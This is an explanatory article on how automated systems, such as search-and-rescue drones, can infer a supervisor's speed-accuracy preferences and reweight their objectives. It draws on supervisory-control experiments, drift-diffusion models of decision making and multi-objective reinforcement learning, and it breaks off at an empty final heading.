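# Inferring a human supervisor's speed-accuracy preferences so an automated system can reweight its objectives

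## The supervisor, the machine and the choice between speed and accuracy

Many automated systems can do a job quickly with more mistakes or slowly with fewer, and their supervisors usually have a preference. That preference varies between people and can change within an afternoon. A system that could infer how much accuracy its supervisor would give up to save time could adjust its behaviour accordingly. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), decision psychology and robotics have each studied parts of this problem.

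The trade-off between speed and accuracy is very general. At a given level of ability, faster decisions contain more errors, because a careful decision needs more information, which takes time to gather. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, described this pattern in insects, rodents and primates. According to *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, every decision process strikes some balance between speed and care, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately, and that balance differs between people.

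### One supervisor, several drones

After an earthquake, one person might oversee a handful of drones that search the rubble for casualties. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) built a realistic simulation of this kind of job in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*. Each drone sweeps its area in strips while a neural network checks the camera images and assigns a confidence to every object that could be a person. If the confidence passes a high threshold, the drone stops and alerts the supervisor. If it passes only a lower threshold, the drone looks around the object some more and sends an alert that expires, then moves on unless the extra look raises the confidence above the high threshold. The supervisor must approve each suspected casualty because networks of this kind mistake rocks and tree limbs for people and also miss real victims.

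Flying speed, altitude and the two thresholds control the search, and all four trade time against errors. The supervisor sets them or confirms the defaults at the start, and can change them for any patch of ground later. From higher up, a camera takes in more ground but people look smaller. *Alt-UAV* (Ryu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how recognition gets worse as a drone climbs. Flying lower or going back for a second look gives better evidence, but according to *Active Visual Perception* (2025) it also uses flight time and reduces the area covered.

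The supervisor mostly does not fly the drones. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the automation runs with a good deal of autonomy, and the human watches and steps in when needed. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divided the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, giving the computer its commands, monitoring how it carries them out, noticing when it fails or finishes, intervening in emergencies, and learning from experience. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, include the need to modify the system's goals among the reasons for stepping in. A supervisor who tells the drones to slow down and look more carefully is modifying the system's goals.

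### Objective functions and weights

Planning software for the drones needs some way to compare one search plan with another. The formula it uses to score its options is its objective function, and the numbers that fix how much each objective counts are the weights. With two objectives the simplest version is

score = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × speed

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on accuracy and whatever remains is the weight on speed.

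*The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 120 people ran a simulated drone search and decided whether each image showed a casualty. One group had only low-resolution images. The other could request a sharper image, but then had to wait while a drone flew to the spot and back. Everyone had two eight-minute sessions, with twenty images in all. Because people classified the images, the speed and accuracy are those of the human and the drones together.

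The last three rows below apply the formula to those results. Speed is the share of the twenty images that people got through, assuming sixty people in each group.

| | Low-resolution images only | Sharper images on request |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 720 | 656 |
| Classified correctly | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Real casualties marked as not casualties | 83 | 49 |
| Score with w = 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
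| Score with w = 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Score with w = 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Abioye and colleagues weighted accuracy at 0.33 and speed at 0.67, and concluded that the two groups performed about equally well. That conclusion depends heavily on w, the weight given to accuracy. The two groups' scores cross at a w of about 0.27. Below that, the faster search with blurrier images scores better, and above it the slower search with sharper images does. The drones and the people perform the same whatever the weight, so the ranking changes only with how much someone values a correct answer.

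The value of w is also hard to interpret without knowing how speed and accuracy are scaled. If the speed term counted images per minute, the same preference would need a different w. "Accuracy" here combines missed casualties and false alarms, which a rescue team is unlikely to treat alike.

Sheridan doubted that anyone could write such a formula for a real supervisor. "A precise objective function is seldom if ever available," he wrote, because people have a sense of better and worse only for situations they have thought about. This is a serious objection to asking a supervisor for w outright, but less so to estimating w roughly and correcting it as the work goes on.

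### The frontier and the operating point

Each combination of altitude, flying speed and thresholds gives the drones one speed and one accuracy. Many combinations are not worth using because another is both faster and more accurate. For example, Ryu and colleagues describe how a drone that climbs higher than it must to clear the surrounding buildings makes its targets look smaller and may see little extra ground. Their program therefore looks for the lowest altitude from which the visible area reaches a set fraction of what the cameras would see over flat, empty ground.

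Once the engineer has thrown out the wasteful combinations, the rest form the frontier, the set of speed and accuracy pairs where neither can improve without the other getting worse. The pair at which the drones actually work is their operating point. If that point lies inside the frontier, the engineer can improve it without consulting the supervisor, because another setting is better whatever the supervisor prefers. On the frontier, more accuracy takes more time, and engineering alone cannot determine how much accuracy to choose. That choice depends on the weight, which determines which point has the highest score.

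Sheridan gave a similar account, in which limits on time, money or energy, or the laws of nature, make some results unattainable. He noted that a supervisor typically does not know where the boundary of attainable results lies, and so cannot sensibly say what to ask for. In one remedy he described, by Wierzbicki and colleagues, the user names a desired result and says roughly how much each attribute matters. The computer returns the best achievable point, and the user tries again from there. Roseborough was extending the method to steering a large vessel, where the user had to balance time and energy against deviation from the ideal path and final position.

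### Why one factory setting is not enough

A supervisor judges the machine on the scenario at hand, and a balance between speed and accuracy fixed by the manufacturer may not suit that scenario. Hussein and colleagues accept, though, that hard-coded parameters can give good overall performance across different scenarios.

The best balance between speed and accuracy can change with the mission and the terrain. Abioye and colleagues point out that when a rescue operation has plenty of ground teams, they can check doubtful sightings, so quick, rough reports are useful. As teams run short, each false alarm takes one away from somebody who needs it, and a slower, more accurate search becomes better. Barr and colleagues expect a supervisor to want different settings for dense forest and for desert. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare,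 Cummings and colleagues, 2012) calls planners with preset weights brittle for this reason, because they can consider only the variables their designers thought of, at the importance the designers gave them.

The machine can sometimes track these changes without involving the supervisor. To do so, it must sense the relevant facts and work out how its behaviour should change in response. Hussein and colleagues think this is very difficult in real environments, where events occur that no designer modelled. For example, if the supervisor hears over the radio that two ground teams are stuck behind a collapsed bridge, the camera images will not show this.

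Supervisors also have different priorities from one another and from the people who wrote the objective function. Clare and colleagues recount an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft. The instructions encouraged them to maximise the value of the targets and minimise mission time. On those two measures alone, the best plans came from the interface that did not let people change the planner's weights. Yet the participants said afterwards that they had set their own tolerances for risk and had considered more than time and target value, and they gave their highest ratings to the interface with the most control over the weights. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result shows why it is hard to measure whether reweighting helps, since the answer depends on whose objective function is used.

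### The proposal to change the weights

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass published a survey in 2020 of computational trust models, which estimate mathematically how far a person trusts a machine. They wrote that automation can change the weights of its objectives while it is in use, in response to either the state of the task or the supervisor's subjective preferences. In their example, speed and accuracy both matter, and a supervisor who cares more about accuracy will trust a machine more if it helps them work accurately than if it helps them work fast.

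The proposal is a form of behaviour adaptation, one of three kinds of adaptation that they list. Behaviour adaptation changes what the machine does. In this case, reweighting makes the drones fly lower or wait for higher confidence. A related method, in which the machine changes its settings after it estimates that trust has fallen, is also behaviour adaptation. Transparency adaptation changes how much the machine shows about its own workings. In the drone search, that might mean displaying the network's confidence only when the supervisor has attention to spare. Adaptation of the level of autonomy changes how much of the work the machine does by itself, for instance whether a drone inspects a doubtful object alone or hands the controls to the supervisor. Some systems of this last kind also use "weights", but those blend the human's steering commands with the machine's and don't set how much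 accuracy counts against speed. A drone can hand over the controls without changing its objective function.

The survey argues the speed-accuracy point but does not test it. *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (2019), by the same researchers, had already included a speed-accuracy compromise in a model fitted to data from 33 people. The drone search by Abioye and colleagues partly fits the argument. People who could request sharper images reported more trust in the drones and rated performance higher than people who could not, although the two groups scored about the same under the 0.33 weighting. Perhaps they gave accuracy more weight than that formula does, since the experimenters had warned them that a wrong classification could lead to deaths. Abioye and colleagues favour another explanation, that the extra feature made people feel in control and equipped with the right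 tools. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability (Lee and See, 2004, *Trust in automation*). Because these goals are the person's own, a fast search aid may work as its makers intended and still earn little trust from a supervisor who wants certainty before sending out a team.

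Reliance is the supervisor's behaviour, such as accepting an alert or letting the drones work without intervening. Trust influences reliance. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) reports a study in which 32 people supervised a drone swarm that recommended whether to collect possible targets. Trust accounted for a significant part of the link between how reliable the swarm was and how often people relied on it. More reliable advice led people to accept good recommendations more often but made them worse at rejecting bad ones.

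However, people's trust in a system doesn't always match their use of it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they do not trust very much. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, who trusted their human teachers but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish, and doubted AI systems but used them because they were private and always available. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that counting how often someone uses a system is a poor substitute for asking what they think of it.

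### The loop

Reweighting is a loop. Suppose the drones start with a low weight on accuracy. They fly high and fast, and after ten minutes the supervisor has dealt with six false alarms and judges the search careless. The system can't observe that judgement directly, so it has to infer it from the supervisor's answer, if it asks, or from an action, such as lowering the altitude or rechecking ground that a drone has already cleared. From this evidence the system estimates a higher weight on accuracy. The drones then fly lower and slower, and the supervisor judges the new search.

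Working versions of this approach exist for related problems. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a human and a robot search sites for threats and may differ in how they weigh mission time against the risk of harm. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes a robot that estimates the person's weights during the search and adopts them as its own.

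The gap between trust and reliance can cause errors when the system estimates the supervisor's preferences. A supervisor who rechecks every alert may want more accuracy or may just have time to spare, while one who accepts every alert may be satisfied with the drones or too busy to check. If the system confuses these causes, it will shift the weight in the wrong direction, and the next round of behaviour will start from that error.

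Even if a system estimates the supervisor's preferences correctly, it may treat the same stretch of rubble differently on two passes because it keeps changing its weights. People trust machines partly because they can predict them, so these changes may reduce the supervisor's trust. Hussein and colleagues suggest that an interface that tells the supervisor about each change might partly compensate.

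## How a preference becomes a speed and an accuracy

A weight on accuracy selects one point on the frontier, so its effect on behaviour depends on the frontier's shape. Nobody knows that shape exactly for a drone search, but psychologists have a good mathematical account of it for a much simpler task, choosing between two answers on unclear evidence, such as whether a blurred image shows a person.

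### The drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, someone looking at a blurred image receives a stream of small clues, some of which point the wrong way. A running total x starts at zero, rises with clues for the correct answer and falls with clues for the wrong one. The person answers as soon as the total reaches a threshold, which is z for the correct answer and −z for the wrong one. Errors happen when misleading clues carry the total to −z first.

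In symbols, the change in the total over a short time dt is

dx = v dt + dW

where v, the drift, is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up. It is higher when the image is clearer or the person is better at the task. The other term, dW, is random noise, set here to unit size.

Waiting improves accuracy because the signal grows faster than the noise. Without thresholds, the total after t seconds would average vt, with a standard deviation of √t. With v = 1, the average after a quarter of a second is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the total is often on the wrong side of zero. After four seconds, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the total is rarely on the wrong side.

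The threshold determines how long the person waits. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give general formulas for errors and time, which with unit noise become

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vz))

mean decision time = (z/v) × tanh(vz)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Raising z increases both accuracy and time. With v = 1, a threshold of 1 gives 88% accuracy in 0.76 seconds on average, and a threshold of 2 gives 98% in 1.93 seconds. These times cover only the deliberation, and taking in the image and pressing a key add some more time whatever the threshold.

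No other way of using the same evidence gives a better tradeoff between speed and accuracy. The model is the continuous form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Barnard and Wald developed independently in the 1940s. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that this test needs the fewest observations on average for given error rates. The two formulas therefore trace out the frontier as z rises from zero, and setting z selects the operating point. Much of the advantage comes from stopping early when the evidence happens to be clear. With v = 1, a person who always answers after exactly one second is right 84% of the time, while someone who uses a threshold and takes one second on average is right 92% of the time.

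The model reproduces the spread of people's reaction times, with many quick answers and a long tail of slow ones. But this simplest version also predicts that errors take as long as correct answers, which often isn't true of people, and that accuracy approaches 100% with enough time, which people rarely achieve. Researchers fix both faults by letting the drift vary from one decision to the next, but the extended version has no such simple formulas.

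### The exchange rate

Suppose that a supervisor wants to maximise

utility = accuracy − λ × time

The exchange rate λ is the accuracy that the supervisor would give up to save one second. If λ is 0.18 per second, saving a tenth of a second is worth 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. This is another form of the weighted score from the previous section, with λ equal to (1 − w)/w when speed is defined as minus the number of seconds. Unlike w, λ has units, so nobody has to guess how the two objectives were scaled.

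Raising the threshold a little adds some accuracy and some time, and this is worthwhile as long as the extra accuracy per extra second is greater than λ. The returns diminish quickly. With v = 1, going from a coin toss (z = 0) to z = 1 gains 38 percentage points in 0.76 seconds. Going on to z = 2 gains only another 10 points and takes a further 1.17 seconds. At the best threshold, the gain from waiting has fallen to exactly λ, which means that

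λ = v² / (2vz + sinh(2vz))

where sinh is a function that grows almost exponentially. The right-hand side always falls as z rises, so each λ has exactly one best threshold. Edwards published an equivalent condition in 1965, which Bogacz and colleagues derive again. They describe the decision maker as minimising a cost per second plus a cost per error, and λ is the first cost divided by the second.

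With v = 1, a threshold of 1 (0.76 seconds per image) is best when λ is about 0.18 per second, and a threshold of 2 (1.93 seconds) is best when λ is about 0.03. The slower person therefore acts as if they would give up less than a fifth as much accuracy to save a second as the faster person would. *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain* describes a related model in which a single ratio between costs and rewards takes the place of λ. Experimenters can change that ratio by changing the payoffs or telling people to hurry, and accuracy and decision time then rise or fall together.

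### What a more able machine should copy

Suppose a machine with twice the drift, v = 2, takes over from the person with v = 1 and z = 1. The results differ greatly depending on whether it copies the person's accuracy, time or exchange rate. The last column gives the utility to a supervisor whose λ is 0.18.

| | Threshold | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person (v = 1) | 1.00 | 88% | 0.76 s | 0.75 |
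| Machine copies the accuracy | 0.50 | 88% | 0.19 s | 0.85 |
| Machine copies the time | 1.53 | 99.8% | 0.76 s | 0.86 |
| Machine copies λ | 0.91 | 97% | 0.43 s | 0.90 |

A machine that copies the person's accuracy uses all its extra ability to go faster, and makes errors it could have avoided by taking slightly longer. If it copies the person's time instead, it uses all that ability to be more accurate, but the last third of a second adds less than three percentage points. A machine that copies λ is both faster and more accurate than the person, who could never have demonstrated this combination of speed and accuracy because they could never have reached it.

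The supervisor's preference is λ rather than the operating point, because the operating point also depends on the decision maker's ability. It should therefore move whenever that ability changes, even if the supervisor's wishes stay the same. For example, if fog halves the person's drift to 0.5, keeping 88% accuracy would take about three seconds per image. At λ = 0.18, that is worse than guessing at random immediately. The best choice in the fog is 66% accuracy in 0.44 seconds.

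The best decision time is short when evidence is very good, because a brief look is enough, and also when it is very poor, because a longer look adds too little to be worth the time. Bogacz and colleagues calculate that deliberation should last longest when the task is hard enough to produce about 13.5% errors. For λ = 0.18, that maximum is about 0.77 seconds. A quick decision can therefore come from an expert or from someone who sensibly stopped looking because more evidence would add little, so speed alone is a poor clue to either ability or preference.

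The same paper gives a version of the optimality condition that contains only the error rate, the mean decision time and the relative penalty for an error. An observer who measures accuracy as well as speed could use it to calculate λ without measuring v separately. The calculation works only if the person being observed has found their own best threshold. Otherwise, the result would partly reflect a lack of skill rather than a preference.

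A λ copied from a person's own decisions may also be wrong for a machine because it can reflect the person's own costs of deliberation. *Normative decision rules in changing environments* includes in these both explicit costs, such as a price for gathering evidence, and missed opportunities. Effort and boredom probably matter too. A supervisor who hurries through images because the work is tedious may be happy for a machine to take longer, particularly if the supervisor can do something else while it works. The machine's λ should reflect how much the supervisor values saving the machine's time.

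### How people set their own threshold

If λ is a matter of taste, no value of it is wrong. To judge how well people set their threshold, researchers need a standard that leaves taste out, and the usual one is reward rate, the number of correct answers per second. Gold and Shadlen suggested in 2002 that people choose the threshold that maximises it. If a gap of D seconds separates the end of one decision from the start of the next, and errors bring no extra delay,

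reward rate = accuracy / (mean decision time + D)

Under this standard, the task determines λ. At the best threshold, λ equals the reward rate, because a person who thinks for an extra second gives up the correct answers they could have earned in that second. With v = 1 and a two-second gap, the best choice is 79% accuracy in 0.37 seconds, and λ is 0.33. With a one-second gap, errors matter less because the next chance comes sooner, so the best choice is 69% accuracy in 0.15 seconds, and λ is 0.60.

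In *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) tested this standard on 80 people. Twenty judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and sixty judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid. Each block lasted a fixed number of minutes and each correct answer earned one cent, so participants earned most by maximising their reward rate. The best earner in each group of twenty also won $100.

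People took more care when the gaps were longer, as the theory predicts. On average, though, they were slower and more accurate than they would have been at the threshold that would have earned them the most. The top 30% of earners closely matched the predicted relation between errors and time, while some of the lowest earners took about ten times as long to decide as other people. Sorting people by earnings partly guarantees this pattern, since those near the best threshold earn more. Bogacz and colleagues reply that the match is still informative, because the prediction also assumed that people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes.

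Practice seems to reduce the excess caution. Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, trained 17 people on the dots task in 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions, with five levels of difficulty. A bias towards accuracy dominated the early sessions and then shrank greatly, until people performed nearly optimally when the motion was fairly clear. They settled on one threshold for all five levels instead of learning a separate one for each, and lost very little by doing so.

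More recent experiments also found this caution but did not establish its cause. In *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025) analysed three online experiments with 341 students in total. Some groups had a fixed time for each block and others a fixed number of decisions, and only some were told to score as many points per minute as possible. Every group was too cautious. All of them moved closer to the best threshold over twenty blocks, but Taylor and colleagues point out that tired or bored people would also lower their thresholds. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, people who were given specific advice on how to change their speed and accuracy came close to the best threshold but stayed slightly too cautious.

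Other studies have found that people come close to the best reward rate. In *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015) reanalysed data from a task that gave people evidence through more than one sense, and found near-optimal reward rates. However, Taylor and colleagues note that some studies with good results had changed the task so that responding slowly was the best strategy. People in those studies may have kept to their usual level of caution, which happened to suit the task. The best reward rate is also a little uncertain. *Of monkeys and men* notes that most of this work assumes a threshold that stays constant during a decision, and a threshold that moves could earn somewhat more.

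### Is the caution a preference or a mistake?

One explanation is that people care about being right for its own sake. Maddox and Bohil proposed in 1998 that people balance reward against accuracy, partly because modest payments matter less to them than being correct, and partly because experiments often make errors more noticeable than earnings in their feedback. *A plastic corticostriatal circuit model of adaptation in perceptual decision making* likewise distinguishes an objective reward rate from a subjective one that reflects the person's preference for speed or accuracy.

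Bogacz and colleagues (2010) estimated how strong such a preference would have to be. In one version of their analysis, an error costs the person q times as much as a correct answer earns. The best-fitting q was 0.14 for the top 30% of earners, 0.49 for the middle 60% and 0.98 for the bottom 10%. The middle group behaved as if each error cost them about half a cent, although the experimenters charged nothing for errors in these conditions. A good fit can't establish that the groups had different preferences, because a person who misjudges the task may end up at the same threshold.

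Such a misjudgement could be sensible. Bogacz and colleagues (2006) showed that reward rate falls more steeply below the best threshold than above it. With v = 1 and a two-second gap, the best threshold is about 0.65. Setting it at 1 loses about 4% of the best reward rate, while setting it too low by the same distance loses about 6%. A person who is unsure how long the gaps are, or how good the evidence is, therefore does better to err on the high side. Zacksenhouse and colleagues built a model based on uncertainty about the gaps, and it fitted the results from the 80 people slightly better than a model based on a preference for accuracy. Balci and colleagues separately tested how precisely their participants could judge time intervals, and concluded that uncertainty about time could explain the caution that remained after practice.

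Some slowness can't be explained by a preference. *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset* reports that all its participants could have answered faster without losing accuracy if they had started accumulating evidence later and used a lower threshold. Their performance was inside the speed-accuracy frontier, so it wasn't optimal for any value of λ. The paper suggests that they had too little time to find the best strategy.

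The best reason to think that much of the early caution is a mistake is that it fades over two weeks of practice at the same rate of pay, which a settled taste for accuracy should not do. Some of it may still be a real preference, and nobody has cleanly separated the two. People also have little incentive to find the exact threshold. In the example above, a person who sets it at 1 acts on a λ of 0.18. The λ that maximises reward rate is 0.33, but the person loses only 4% of the possible earnings. A novice's behaviour is therefore a poor measure of λ, and even an expert's may give only a rough one.

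All of these experiments used decisions that take seconds or less, with little or no money at stake. They show that people differ in how much care they take and that the differences have several causes, but not how much accuracy a rescue supervisor would give up for a minute of flying time.

### Where a single exchange rate fails

A constant λ penalizes every second of delay equally, which is wrong when there is a deadline. If a rescue team leaves at noon, a report at 11:50 may be as useful as one at 11:30, but one at 12:05 is useless. The mean decision time also doesn't measure the risk of being late. With v = 1 and z = 1, the mean is 0.76 seconds, but about one decision in ten takes more than 1.5 seconds. When the supervisor needs an answer by a certain time and gains nothing from having it earlier, the machine should use the same time limit and be as accurate as it can within it. If earlier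 answers are also worth something, the machine needs a threshold that falls as the deadline approaches, so that it accepts weaker evidence.

Supervisors may also have a minimum acceptable accuracy. In the fog example, a λ of 0.18 led to 66% accuracy, and many supervisors would refuse to send anyone out on such a report. Suppose they insist on 90%, which takes an average of 0.88 seconds to reach when v = 1 and 3.5 seconds when v = 0.5. No amount of saved time would make them accept a lower accuracy, but above 90% they may care mainly about speed. The machine should then copy the required accuracy and reach it as fast as it can, although copying the accuracy was the least useful way to imitate the person in the table above.

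A limit of this kind can also arise without an explicit rule. Balci and colleagues show that when the penalty for an error exceeds the reward for a correct answer, someone who wants the highest net reward per second should keep their error rate at or below a certain level, however long that takes. This level falls as the penalty grows. If the evidence contains no information, the best policy is to stop answering.

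Some errors can also be worse than others, and then accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose that missing a casualty is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A drone that has to decide without gathering more evidence should then report anything with more than a 10% chance of being a person. Most of its doubtful reports will be wrong, so its accuracy will fall, but it will serve the supervisor better. If the drone can keep looking, it needs one threshold for reporting a casualty and a stricter one for moving on. Setting these thresholds requires knowing how much delay matters and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which changes with the number of ground teams available.

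## How a running system changes the weight of its objectives

If ground teams run short halfway through a search, the drones need a new balance between speed and accuracy mid-flight. A planner can score each available plan on every objective, put the scores on a common scale, multiply each by its weight, add them up and pick the plan with the highest total. When a weight changes, the planner repeats the calculation to find the new balance.

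### From new weights to new behaviour

For their 2012 experiment, Clare and colleagues modified a planner so that people could change its weights during a mission. Four unmanned vehicles searched for moving targets, and the planner could weigh five objectives: covering new ground, carrying out searches the operator had requested, tracking targets already found, destroying hostile targets, and saving fuel. It scored each one as a number without units, so all five could go into the same formula. The tracking score, for instance, compared the targets a plan would track with all the targets available to track.

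Objectives the operator selected had a weight of 1.0, and unselected ones usually had 0.05. The table applies these weights to two invented plans and ignores the other three objectives. Plan A would cover 90% of the unsearched ground and track 20% of the known targets, while plan B would cover 40% and track 90%.

| Objectives selected | Score of plan A | Score of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Covering ground | 0.91 | 0.45 |
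| Tracking targets | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Both | 1.10 | 1.30 |

A weight of 0.05 is enough for an unselected objective to break a near-tie between plans. Destroying hostile targets was the exception, with a weight of 0 unless the operator selected it. Even a tiny positive weight could have led the planner to schedule a strike when the armed aircraft had no higher-value task.

The trade-off between objectives can shift even when their weights stay equal and their scores share a common scale. Tracking the only known target raises the tracking score from 0 to 1, but tracking one of ten known targets raises it by only 0.1. The planner would therefore accept ten times as large a loss on its other objectives to follow a target in the first case as in the second.

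Each vehicle bid for a task according to how much that task would improve the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. New weights change the bids, so when the operator selects tracking, a vehicle close to a known target bids more to follow it. The planner alerted the operator only when it had found a plan at least 5% better than the current one, and the operator could accept, reject or modify the new plan. A margin like this also stops small changes in the weights from constantly redirecting vehicles.

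### What triggers the change

A system can change its behaviour without changing its weights, for example by flying lower in fog. The weights need to change only when the importance of an objective changes.

The state of the task can cause the system to change its weights. An engineer might, for instance, write a rule in advance that raises the weight on accuracy when fewer than three ground teams are free. The rule works even if the supervisor is busy, but only for events that the engineer foresaw and the system can detect.

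A supervisor can also command the change, for example by moving a slider or ticking a box. The system then doesn't have to infer the preference, but the supervisor has to notice that a change is needed, find the time to make it and have some idea of what the new weights will do. Finally, the system can estimate the supervisor's preference and change the weights to match. This takes the least effort from the supervisor, but they may not notice when the estimate is wrong.

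A system can treat a supervisor's action as a command or as evidence about a preference. Suppose the supervisor makes one drone fly lower over a collapsed school. If the system treats this as a command, it changes only that drone's flight over the school. If it treats the action as evidence that the supervisor cares more about accuracy than it had estimated, it slows every drone down. That would be a mistake if the supervisor intervened only because they knew the school had been full. Commands should also normally take priority over estimated preferences, or the system could gradually undo an order from a few minutes earlier.

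### Operators who set the weights themselves

Clare and colleagues tested commands of this kind on 30 students and researchers with an average age of 21. Each supervised two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. Ten moving targets, some friendly and some hostile, started out hidden. The operators had to identify each target the vehicles found and approve every missile launch.

In an experiment by Clare and colleagues, ten people worked with a fixed objective function, which favoured plans that assigned many high-priority tasks and kept switching times short. Another ten could select one of five objectives at a time. The last ten could select any combination, with equal weight on each. The experiment offered only on/off choices, not adjustable weights, because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

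Each participant carried out two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders stayed the same: track every target and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, the orders changed every five minutes, from covering as much ground as possible, to searching the southern part of the map, to tracking targets closely, to destroying all hostile targets. The orders in this mission prohibited any attack for the first ten minutes.

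Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the interfaces. The three groups covered similar amounts of ground, found and tracked similar numbers of targets, and destroyed similar numbers of hostile ones. With groups of only ten, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

People who could select several objectives had better situational awareness (knowledge of what is going on). They were more accurate than the fixed-function group at relabelling unknown targets after new intelligence arrived. They also answered questions about the mission more accurately than people limited to one objective, though their lead over the fixed-function group on these questions was borderline. In the mission with changing orders, they replied to messages faster than the fixed-function group at two points, which suggests that they had attention to spare.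 This difference did not appear when the orders stayed the same.

The people with several selectable objectives also rated their own performance and confidence higher than people in the other two groups did, but they were no more satisfied with the plans. One of them complained that the planner made obviously poor decisions and wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." These people had access to the weights but did not learn from this how the planner used them. Clare and colleagues report that trust fell when a plan looked illogical, whatever its actual quality.

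In the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when finding targets came first, people limited to one objective at a time found more targets than the others. But the only three people who destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it were in this group. The weight of 0 could not prevent this, since an operator could still select the objective and approve a launch. People in this group changed the objective function about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for those who could combine objectives. Clare and colleagues think the extra switching probably created more chances for error, but inexperience, poor training or a bad interface could also explain the three mistakes.

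Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had suggested that operators would need fewer mental steps to judge plans if the planner's objectives matched their own. The quicker replies are consistent with this idea, as is an earlier resource-allocation study described in the 2012 paper. In that study, people who chose and ranked the criteria for an automated search performed about as well as people who planned more manually, but needed fewer steps.

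In the six-person study by Forest and colleagues, ratings were also better, but results on the official criteria were not. Participants could weight target value, risk, missiles used, distance and mission time. They found adjusting the weights intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more. They had up to 15 minutes to plan before the mission began, so the study provides little evidence about changing weights under pressure.

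None of these studies directly tested the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In the 2012 experiment, the simulated sensors never missed a target in view or raised a false alarm, so flying slowly could not improve recognition. Selecting fuel efficiency slowed the vehicles, but the operator gained fewer trips back to refuel. The experiment shows that people can reweight a planner during a busy mission without obvious extra work and that they feel better about the outcome, but not that they know the right weight for accuracy.

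### Systems that learn their behaviour

A planner that searches for a new plan each time can use the new weights. Many robots instead follow a policy, a rule for choosing actions that software has learned by trial and error. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the software receives one number as a reward for each step and learns to maximise the total. If that number combined speed and accuracy with w = 0.5 during training, the finished policy keeps that balance even if w is changed later.

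One solution is to train and store several policies with different weights. Engineers measure the speed and accuracy of each policy, and when w changes, the system calculates each policy's weighted score and switches to the policy with the highest. Covering two objectives in steps of a tenth takes 11 sets of weights, but covering five takes 1,001, which is why *Demonstration-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) describes this approach as hard to extend to complex tasks.

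Stored policies also make behaviour change in jumps. In the drone search by Abioye and colleagues, sharper images became the better choice at a w of about 0.27. Lu and colleagues use the term "corner weights" for points like this, where the best policy changes. A system with only two modes, sharper and less sharp images, would behave identically at 0.30 and 0.90 but switch modes between 0.26 and 0.28. Picking the wrong mode near the corner weight lowers the score only slightly, because the two modes score almost equally there. But a tiny revision to the system's estimate of w could switch the mode, and the supervisor might see no reason for the change.

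The alternative is a single policy that takes the weights as an input, along with what the robot currently observes. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network of this kind for tasks where the importance of objectives changes over time. For each action, the network predicts a separate future reward for every objective. In a drone search, it might predict that climbing would save a lot of time and lose some accuracy. The system multiplies each prediction by the objective's current weight, adds the results, and takes the action with the highest total, so new weights can change the next action without retraining.

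The network must be trained on many different weights, and could lose what it learned about earlier ones. According to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), the training procedure occasionally draws new weights at random. It scores each stored experience with both the current weights and some earlier ones, and keeps a varied set of experiences for training. Abels and colleagues found that, across several patterns of weight change, this combination beat the methods they adapted for comparison. The network must still generalise to weights not used in training, so an engineer should check its speed and accuracy across the whole range of weights a supervisor might choose.

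### A balanced mode that no weights select

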